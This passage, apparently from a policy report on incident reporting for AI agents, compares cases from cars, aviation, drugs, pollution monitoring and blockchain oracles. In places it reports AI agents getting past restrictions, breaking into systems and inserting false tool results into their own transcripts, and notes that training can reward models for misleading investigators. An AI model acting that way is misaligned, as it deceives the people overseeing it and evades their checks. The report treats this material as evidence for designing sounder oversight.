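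Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, make a broader case for independent reporting in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They are responding to New York's RAISE Act, which applies to the developers of the largest models. They argue that an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is used than on the computing power behind its model. Developers also can't observe incidents involving open-weight models that other people run. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents.

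This argument is strong because the rule would cover the shoe shop even if it ran a downloaded model, but the shop would still be reporting on itself. A report from a customer or an outside researcher is more independent but harder to verify, because these outsiders usually lack the agent's logs and may be competitors or want compensation. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest and for common standards, which do not yet exist, for reporting and analysing incidents. They also warn that some training methods reward models for misleading investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

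They also recommend making reports easier to file. That change alone could bring in many unsupported reports. Posting a review on Base costs almost nothing, and more than 99% of the reviews there came with no evidence of any dealings with the agent. A reporting system could ask for evidence that an investigator can check with a third party. For a refund, a bank statement would do, because the payment provider has a matching record. A customer who only suspects that an agent read their private messages may have no such evidence.

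## How much goes unreported in other industries?

Nobody yet knows what share of AI agents' failures reaches a regulator or a public registry, because nobody has a full count of failures to compare the reports with. Other industries have worked on this problem for decades. Their regulators also rely on reports from companies and people who may look bad in them, and researchers have found ways to estimate how much those reports leave out.

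### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The car braked, ran into her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

Cruise had one day to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The report form includes a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, Cruise omitted the dragging from both its report of 3 October and its update of 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

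Cruise had known about the dragging since the first night. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The report found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The staff who met NHTSA that morning planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself". The part showing the dragging did not play properly, and nobody described it aloud.

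NHTSA asked for a copy, which Cruise sent at 1.40pm. Cruise submitted its written report at 2.37pm, so when the report arrived, NHTSA already had proof that it was incomplete.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the report, and a senior lawyer who did know was one of the two people responsible for approving it. Before the October update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One, thinking only of the pedestrian's medical condition, said there was none, and the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have checked the October report.

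Cruise gave other authorities incomplete accounts too.

| Authority | What Cruise left out | How the authority learned the rest | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The dragging, from a briefing and two written reports | It watched the video that Cruise had sent | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The dragging, from a briefing on 3 October | From another government agency, by its own account | Suspension of its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
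| California Public Utilities Commission | The dragging, from a phone call on 3 October | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, two weeks after the commission asked for footage | $112,500 penalty |
| Federal prosecutors | The dragging, from the first written report to NHTSA | Through an investigation by the FBI and the transport department's inspector general | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

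The California Public Utilities Commission set out its allegations in *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023). It also accused Cruise of misleading the public with a blog post saying the company had "proactively shared information". Claims Journal (2024) reports that the eventual penalty was the maximum available, $7,500 for each of 15 days.

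The omission is clear, but whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is less so. Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed the regulators, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. The admission deserves more weight because Cruise made it against its own interest. Still, it is odd to deliberately omit something from a report an hour after sending the regulator a video of it. Perhaps the people involved cared more about showing that another driver had caused the crash, which was true, than about reporting what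 their own car did next.

The omission came to light because NHTSA had received the recording as well as the company's description. With only the written report, NHTSA might not have learned about the dragging until November or later, because even then GM had to press Cruise to include it. AI regulators often won't have evidence equivalent to the recording. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer is expected to provide a root-cause analysis but not the logs behind it.

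Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and nobody seems to have noticed the gaps until the San Francisco case prompted the review.

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by GM. The suspension probably mattered much more. It came three weeks after the crash and took effect immediately, while NHTSA's penalty took almost a year. A regulator that can stop a company from operating can put more pressure on it to report than one that can only fine it.

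### NHTSA's standing order and its 2025 changes

Cruise filed its reports under a standing order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order covers crashes on public roads involving automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

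The order starts the reporting period earlier than the AI incident laws do. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has notice of a crash once it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if the allegation is unverified. The company can't wait until it has finished investigating to report the crash, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. But the order does little about a company that fails to notice a crash.

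The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several duties.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days, update only if there is new information |
| Minor damage involving an automated driving system | Monthly report, with no minimum amount of damage | Monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
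| A month without crashes | Report stating that there were none | No report |
| A crash that concerns two covered companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Much of this reduction seems sensible, because a report due in five days can contain more than one due in a day, and officials learn little from minor scrapes.

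Ending the requirement to file a monthly report even when there were no crashes is harder to defend. A company that must declare "no crashes in May" can hide a crash only by making a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. The same requirement would be a very small burden for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash, and many arrived in a single batch. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, 2025). That may well be true, but the audit began with reports that Tesla did eventually send, and NHTSA would have had much less to go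 on without them.

Outsiders see less than NHTSA does. The order lets companies claim three parts of a report as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA removes the claimed material from the data it publishes each month, although it can later reject the claim. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative, so a journalist reading a redacted version could not have spotted the omission.

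In its 2026 notice, NHTSA also turned down requests for independent verification of reports, including a suggestion to use cryptographic audit ledgers. It argued that verification would delay urgent information, and that it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints. Delay is a good argument against checking a report before a company files it, but a much weaker one against checking a random sample afterwards.

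### Estimating what nobody reported

Comparing company reports with another list of the same kind of incident can reveal individual omissions and also let us estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Ecologists developed the estimation method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many are marked.

Suppose one list has n1 incidents, another has n2, and m incidents appear on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n2, is an estimate of the share of all incidents that the first list caught, n1 / N. Setting the two equal and solving for the total gives

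N = (n1 × n2) / m

Imagine that shops report 40 unapproved refunds by their agents to a consumer authority. Payment providers separately identify 30, of which 12 are also in the shops' reports. The shops reported 12 of the 30 refunds the providers found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all unapproved refunds, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 different refunds, so about 42 are on neither.

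METR used similar reasoning when it sampled 100 posts from the agents' message board and looked for the matching actions in OpenAI's transcripts. It did not need a total, so it calculated only the share of posts that had a match.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption is often false, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 20 spectacular and 80 dull, and each list includes 90% of the spectacular ones but only 10% of the dull ones. Each list then has 18 + 8 = 26 incidents. On average about 17 will appear on both, so the estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. This is about 60 too low because both lists omit most of the dull incidents.

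Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would tell us little about the true number of AI incidents. Both depend heavily on the press, so they would have many incidents in common, and an estimate based on that overlap would be too low.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the shops in the example left out 9 of the 12 shared refunds because a payment provider had already reported them. The shops' list would shrink from 40 to 31 and the overlap from 12 to 3, so the estimate would jump from 100 to 31 × 30 / 3 = 310. Bad record matching also inflates the estimate, because two descriptions of one incident then count as two incidents. NHTSA's 2025 change creates this problem for comparing car makers' reports with those of the companies that supply or operate the driving systems. NHTSA had to warn readers that duplicate reports could push totals above the number of crashes,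 but those duplicates also provided the overlap that the formula needs.

### Workplace injuries and drug reactions

Rosenman and colleagues (2006) applied the method to Michigan in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* The US government's main count of workplace injuries comes from a survey that employers fill in from their own records. The researchers matched the survey's Michigan cases from 1999 to 2001 with other state and federal records, including workers' compensation claims.

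Matching alone indicated that the national system had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Capture-recapture raised the figure to as much as 68% by adding an estimate of the cases missing from every database. For injuries alone, the figures were 60% and 67%.

The sources were not fully independent. A worker who fears being fired may neither tell the employer nor claim compensation, and would then be missing from every list, which would make 68% too low. Failed matches, or compensation cases that did not meet the survey's definition of an injury, would make it too high. Such errors make the exact figure uncertain, but they seem unlikely to account for most of a gap this size.

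Drug safety researchers measure underreporting by going through patients' records or monitoring a ward closely, counting the harmful reactions, and checking how many were reported to the authorities. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

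Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for serious reactions.

These voluntary systems rely largely on doctors and other health workers, who usually have little to fear from reporting a drug's side effects. Many reactions probably go unreported because people are busy or aren't sure that the drug was responsible. So a very large share can go unreported without anyone hiding them. An AI operator can also be busy or unsure of the cause, and has a reason not to report as well.

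The 94% and the 68% shouldn't be applied to AI agents, because the reporting duties and the kinds of harm are too different. The drug studies' method would be more useful. An authority could choose a sample of operators, read all of their agents' transcripts for a week alongside the counterparties' records, and compare the failures it found with the reports it had received. That would be expensive, but it would produce the first reporting rate for AI agents.

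### Device reports that the public could not see

Sometimes a company reports a problem and the regulator keeps the report out of public view. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, which doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous products. For about two decades, the FDA let makers of certain devices report well-known problems in periodic summaries, which it left out of that database.

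The journalist Christina Jewett reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Kaiser Health News, March 2019) that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate system since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have greatly underestimated how often staplers failed. The FDA ended the programme later that year and released the old data, which covered more than five million incidents.

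The summaries were a reasonable way to spare officials from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but the FDA could still have published the totals. AI regulators will face the same choice, because California already exempts AI incident reports from its public records law. Confidential details are a good reason to withhold a report's text, but rarely the number of reports.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

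American aviation gets many people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same early descent and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

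A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

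FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The agency can still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It may then record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence to hold a licence.
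- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Filing a report doesn't protect a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule, and separate investigators handle accidents. These conditions largely resolve the worry that GovAI's proposed safe harbours would protect reckless AI companies.

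The system has collected well over a million reports, but they can't be used to calculate accident or error rates. People choose whether to file, and they have more reason to file when they think the FAA may find out anyway. If air traffic control introduced software that caught every altitude error, reports of altitude errors would probably rise even if pilots were making fewer of them. Several people may also report the same event, and the reports do not include a count of the flights on which nothing went wrong. NASA therefore treats the number of reports of a problem as a minimum for how often it occurred.

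NHTSA's data has a similar limitation. The agency declined to collect total mileage under its standing order, and says the reports are not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. An AI company with many incident reports may likewise have worse agents, more agents or better monitoring.

### What AI companies could borrow

An outside recipient for reports would be the easiest feature to copy. A body with technical expertise and no power to fine anyone could receive reports of near misses, ask follow-up questions and warn other developers. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents getting past their restrictions. An early warning might have led other companies to look for the same behaviour in their own tests, much as a shared warning could have helped TWA's pilots.

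The ten-day limit and the exclusion of deliberate violations would also transfer fairly well. The exclusion of accidents would too, if incidents that caused real harm to outsiders still went to the regulator. The confidential channel should add to mandatory reports, not replace them.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI reports than for aviation reports. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so removing a name and a flight number usually protects the reporter. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and an account of 700 agents breaking into a model-hosting site would identify OpenAI even with all the names removed. Anonymity would work better for operators, since thousands of shops might use a refund agent.

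The incentives depend even more on who is reporting. A pilot reports as an individual, has a personal licence to protect, and is on board if the aircraft crashes. AI engineers have no such licence, so a regulator's promise not to suspend it gives them no reason to report. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, so a reporting system would have to protect them from that.

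A company's report is different because it passes through lawyers and communications staff, as Cruise's did. The term "inadvertent" is also hard to apply to an organisation in which some people knew about a problem and others did not. The five-year condition would also fit companies badly, because a developer that runs millions of agent tasks could lose its protection early and then have little reason to keep reporting.

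Another advantage in aviation is that several people usually witness the same error. A captain who would rather keep quiet knows that the co-pilot or the controller may file a report. At an AI company, the comparable witnesses are the engineers and security staff who can read the transcripts. An omission would be harder to keep hidden if each of them could report separately than if the company filed one official report, especially in a case like Cruise's, where more than 100 employees knew what the report had left out.

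## What happens when the regulated party runs the measuring instrument?

A company that writes its own incident report can leave something out, as Cruise did. Automatic recording removes that choice, but somebody still owns the instrument, decides when it runs and keeps the data. Car makers and local governments have been in that position for decades. In several cases outsiders took their own measurements, and the comparison showed how far the official record was from reality.

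### Diesel cars that were clean in the laboratory

Before a new car model can go on sale in the United States, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test, which the manufacturer usually runs itself. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed sequence makes the results comparable, but it also makes a test easy to tell apart from a real journey.

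In November 2012, engineers at West Virginia University began discussing a project to measure diesel cars' emissions on real roads, at the request of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group. The project was small, with a proposed budget of about $194,000 and an eventual award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In later slides, the same team at the university's emissions centre credited serendipity with "a major role" in what followed (CAFEE, 2019).

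Besch, Thiruvengadam, Kappanna and colleagues (2014) fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, they also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the three cars on rollers in its own laboratory.

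Both cars were Volkswagens that met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

Neither the extra strain of real driving on an engine nor the lower precision of portable equipment explains a factor of 35, especially since the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road with the same kind of equipment. But the study could not show why the Volkswagens were so much dirtier outside the laboratory.

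The California regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pursued that question for more than a year, while Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The regulators then made clear that they would not approve the company's diesel models for the next year without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised when a car was being tested and ran the full emissions controls only during tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

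ICCT (2014) had meanwhile published a wider comparison covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Its data on European cars came from third parties, nearly all of which belonged to the European Commission's working group on road testing. The EU later added an on-road test to its approval process.

The West Virginia team needed nothing from Volkswagen except its cars. An outsider can test some AI agents in a similar way. A consumer authority could buy shoes from the fictional shop, ask for refunds it was not entitled to, and compare the refunds its bank received with those in the shop's log. This would work best if the agent could not tell the authority's orders from anyone else's. It would not work for agents that deal only with their operator's internal systems, because an outsider cannot give them a task.

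### Worse air on unmonitored days

An accurate instrument can still produce misleading data if people know when it is running. Under the Clean Air Act, many American sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the other five days, to compare the air over these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

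The six-day cycle makes this a good natural experiment. Pollution follows a seven-day pattern, with less traffic and industry at weekends, but a six-day schedule falls on each weekday once every 42 days. Differences between weekdays therefore cancel out, as do differences in weather over a long enough period.

The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The average difference was under 2%, but Zou traces it mainly to periods of high pollution when a city risked breaking the federal standard. A satellite measures particles in the whole column of air, not just at street level, so it is a rough substitute for a ground monitor, but it is hard to see how the resulting error could vary with the EPA's monitoring schedule.

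It is much less clear who was responsible. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so part of the improvement may have come from residents who drove less in response. Issuing these warnings is legal, and the air is cleaner that day as a result. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing. This suggests that factories timed their emissions, but a pattern across counties can't identify any particular factory.

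The annual average would be too low even if every measurement were accurate and unaltered.

Local governments can also switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. They developed the test on a monitor in Jersey City, which collected about a third fewer samples on alert days. They then applied it to more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors with similarly suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas.

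Some of these shutdowns may be unintentional, since the hot weather that brings smog can also break equipment. Fourteen areas is a small number for a whole country. But an official who sees only the remaining readings would have no reason to suspect either broken equipment or deliberate shutdowns.

Both studies bear on how an authority should sample the transcripts of AI agents. If the authority announces that it will read next week's transcripts, an operator can have a person handle refunds that week or postpone a risky task. The authority would do better to pick a past week at random. This works only if the operator has been recording continuously and accepts that it must explain any gap.

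### Readings that rose when the staff stepped back

China's central government suspected that local officials were tampering with air-pollution readings before reporting them, so it had cities install monitors that sent their readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He et al., 2022) used the date of each switch to estimate how much pollution had gone unreported.

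Their method, regression discontinuity, compares readings just before and just after a cut-off date. Pollution changes from day to day with the weather, but it should not jump to a permanently higher level on the day a city changes its reporting system. They ran 654 such comparisons and found that reported levels of PM10 (particles less than 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed up.

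If the automatic readings were right and the air had not changed, the old reports had averaged about 74% (1 / 1.35) of the true pollution level.

If the new equipment reads higher than the old, that could explain some of the jump, but probably not its pattern. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues report that the underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. A difference between instruments might grow with pollution, but it should not depend much on local incomes. The study can't show which officials changed which readings, or whether some of the gap came from carelessness.

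Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation produced new figures, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old ones.

Automation did not fully solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, examines the outside firms that now run the monitoring stations. The firms' assignments were unrelated to the cities' earlier characteristics, and no firm ran stations in its home city, so the arrangement looked independent. But cities then began buying related services from the firms assigned to them. Officials young enough for promotion drove these purchases, while the reform had no such effect among those aged 58 and over. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed a contract with its firm.

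The contracts could have paid for real improvements, since companies that run monitors may also sell pollution control. But that seems unlikely, because it would mean that only the promotion-minded officials wanted those improvements. An operator that hires a vendor to keep its agents' logs would have the same kind of influence over the vendor, and more of it, because it would also choose the vendor.

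### The crash data that Tesla could not find

The information missing in the pollution studies was about the air, which satellites could also observe, but in a lawsuit, the company that the injured person is suing may hold the only good record.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

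*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui), relying largely on court records, describes how a Tesla's computer compiled a "snapshot" of what its cameras and software had registered before the crash. The car uploaded the snapshot automatically, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. This standard process took moments, and Tesla had the data before the police arrived.

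About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator brought two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

Starting in May 2023, lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked Tesla for the snapshot, and Tesla said it did not have it. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the two explanations.

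| | The plaintiffs | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The copy on Tesla's servers | Tesla filed it properly, and someone later tried to delete it | Searches under the car's two usual identifiers found nothing, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent it |
| The copy in the car | Tesla steered the police away from it, then tried to overwrite it | Tesla believed the police had the computers, and had no reason to try the plaintiffs' "unconventional and untested" recovery methods |
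| Tesla's state of mind | Deliberate concealment | A reasonable mistake, or negligence at worst |

In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that the unit might update itself when it started, which could destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms that let him work from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it five years earlier.

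Judge Beth Bloom ruled in April 2025 that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy anything. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. The plaintiffs had asked for a default judgment, which requires very strong proof of bad faith. Her ruling therefore means they failed to prove concealment, but it doesn't establish how the data went missing.

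The trial did not settle that either. According to Law360, a Tesla manager testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but could not say how or why. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) denied a cover-up and said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the data was neither deleted nor corrupted. Perhaps someone removed one copy, or the index entry that led to it, while the underlying files stayed on other servers.

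The snapshot also helped Tesla, which makes an accident seem more believable. In the reconstructed video, the car detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is just under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs used the video to argue that the car had registered the danger and given no warning, while Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver could have stopped.

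In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The $243 million award against the company consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages.

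Tesla complains that the argument over the data inflamed the jury, although the judge had held that it was irrelevant to punitive damages. The appeal court will have to decide whether it did. If Tesla is right, losing track of a record that partly supported its defence cost the company a lot of money.

A Florida state judge was less lenient in another fatal-crash case, finding in October 2025 that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two orders to produce evidence, according to Electrek (2025).

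The Benavides family got the snapshot because the police had kept the computers for five years and a hobbyist, greentheonly, knew how to read them. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What makes a flight recorder different

The plaintiffs compared the car's computer to an airliner's black box. The comparison is fair for what the two devices record, but aviation rules also cover how a black box is built and who takes it after a crash.

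The law prescribes what a flight data recorder must record. For an American airliner built since August 2002, that is 88 kinds of data, including altitude, speed, the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces. Recording both the command and the response lets investigators distinguish a pilot's error from a mechanical fault. A separate recorder captures cockpit voices and other sounds. The data recorder has to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, so the crew does not choose which parts of a flight to record.

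The recorder's memory is in a case built to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours and then overwrites the oldest data.

After an accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the flight recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. The NTSB, which is independent of the aviation regulator and cannot fine anyone, reads the recorders in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer contribute experts, but the NTSB controls the investigation and publishes the findings.

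A company can also benefit when an independent agency investigates. The NTSB also investigates some road crashes. After a Tesla crash in Texas killed a woman in her home, it found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Fewer people would have believed the same statement from Tesla alone.

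Flight recorders sometimes fail. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder could hold only two hours of audio. Nobody cut its power in time after the plane landed, so it overwrote its entire recording of the incident.

### A recorder for AI agents

A prescribed list of contents would be the easiest feature to copy. A standard list for agents could start from the records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep, plus any human approvals. Recording each tool call alongside its result would serve the same purpose as recording a pilot's input alongside the rudder's movement. The list would never be as complete as an airliner's, because an agent can write itself a new program, whereas an aircraft has a fixed set of controls.

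Continuous recording should also transfer well to AI agents. The software could hold each tool call until the recorder acknowledges it, so that a broken recorder would stop the agent instead of leaving an unnoticed gap in the record.

A flight recorder's 25-hour memory would be far too short for an AI agent. People notice a plane crash immediately, so investigators know which recorder they need. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its internal agents had got into the Australian Medicare portal, and an unapproved refund might not be noticed until the end of the financial year. An agent's recorder would have to keep months of data, and the privacy and cost objections to keeping logs would apply to all of it.

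Outside investigators can take custody of an agent's records more easily, in technical terms, than an aircraft's, because they can make an exact copy while the operator carries on working. But no public body has both the duty to seize an agent's records after an incident and the laboratory to read them. METR examined the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation, using files that OpenAI supplied.

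A flight recorder's case protects it from fire and water, but people on board sometimes have an interest in what it records. In 1997 a SilkAir Boeing 737 crashed in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. Both of its recorders had stopped, one after the other, while the aircraft was still cruising normally. American investigators thought a pilot had probably cut the recorders' power and then crashed deliberately, but the Indonesian authorities found the evidence inconclusive. Whatever the cause, the gap in the recordings was obvious, and the earlier data survived.

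An AI agent may be able to put false information into its record as well as leave gaps. Some of the agents under test at OpenAI got false tool results into their transcripts. Investigators found no changes to earlier entries, which a separate system stored, and that is a good argument for keeping an agent's recorder on a machine the agent can't administer. Separate storage didn't keep out the false results, because they were already false when the recorder received them. A pilot would have to tamper with an aircraft's sensors to do the same, whereas an agent often controls the computer that produces its tool results.

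The operator can also reach the recorder and, unlike an airline, need not expect an investigator to collect it. Engineers have proposed software recorders that address one or both of these problems. For the shoe shop, one sensible arrangement would be for an outside company to run the recorder between the agent and the payment provider, and to hold the only credential the provider accepts for refunds. The agent could not then issue a refund without a record or invent the provider's reply. If the agent could also grant store credit through the shop's own database, that route would need a recorder as well.

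## What do attacks on blockchain oracles show?

Blockchain oracles report facts about the outside world to programs that move money automatically, so a wrong report can cost people money within minutes. Because the ledger is public, outsiders can usually trace which report was wrong and who lost money. Few other kinds of attestation have given so many people a financial reason to corrupt them, or left such good records of what happened.

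### How a price feed works

A typical oracle is a price feed, and its typical customer is a lending program. A user deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrows another, and the program needs both prices to tell whether the collateral still covers the loan. A price reaches it in four steps:

1. Sources produce the price. These are exchanges where people trade the coin, or companies that sell exchange-rate data.
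2. Reporters fetch the price, sign it and send it to the ledger.
3. A contract aggregates the reports into one number, for example by averaging them or discarding outliers.
4. The lending contract acts on that number. It grants a loan, or lets other people seize a borrower's collateral.

In 2020 Compound, a large lending program, used a price feed that relied on very few parties. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin, anyone could carry a signed price onto the ledger, but only the exchange Coinbase Pro's signature counted. The contract then compared the price with a recent average on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the ledger itself. *So you want to use a price oracle*, by the security researcher samczsun, explains that such on-ledger prices are always current and open to everyone, but an attacker can easily move them.

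### Synthetix and the faulty source

Synthetix was a platform for trading tokens that tracked other assets, including the South Korean won. On 25 June 2019, one of its commercial data sources began intermittently reporting a price for the won that was 1,000 times too high.

The oracle's outlier filter should have discarded the bad figure. But Synthetix wrote in its post-mortem that an earlier, unrelated outage had left only two sources for the won, and that its error reporting had not detected this. With only two numbers, so far apart, a filter can't be used to identify the outlier. The oracle averaged them, which would give about 500 times the true price.

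A trading bot exploited the error and made over $1 billion in paper profit in less than an hour. Users reported the problem, and the chief technology officer stopped the feed, which froze all trading. The bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in return for a bug bounty, and CoinDesk (2019) quotes the founder as saying that no funds were lost. Synthetix added more sources and better error handling.

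Nobody had lied or attacked anything before the bot started trading. The most important mistake was the earlier one, when a source went silent and nobody noticed. Synthetix got its money back only because a stranger cooperated.

### Compound and the single market

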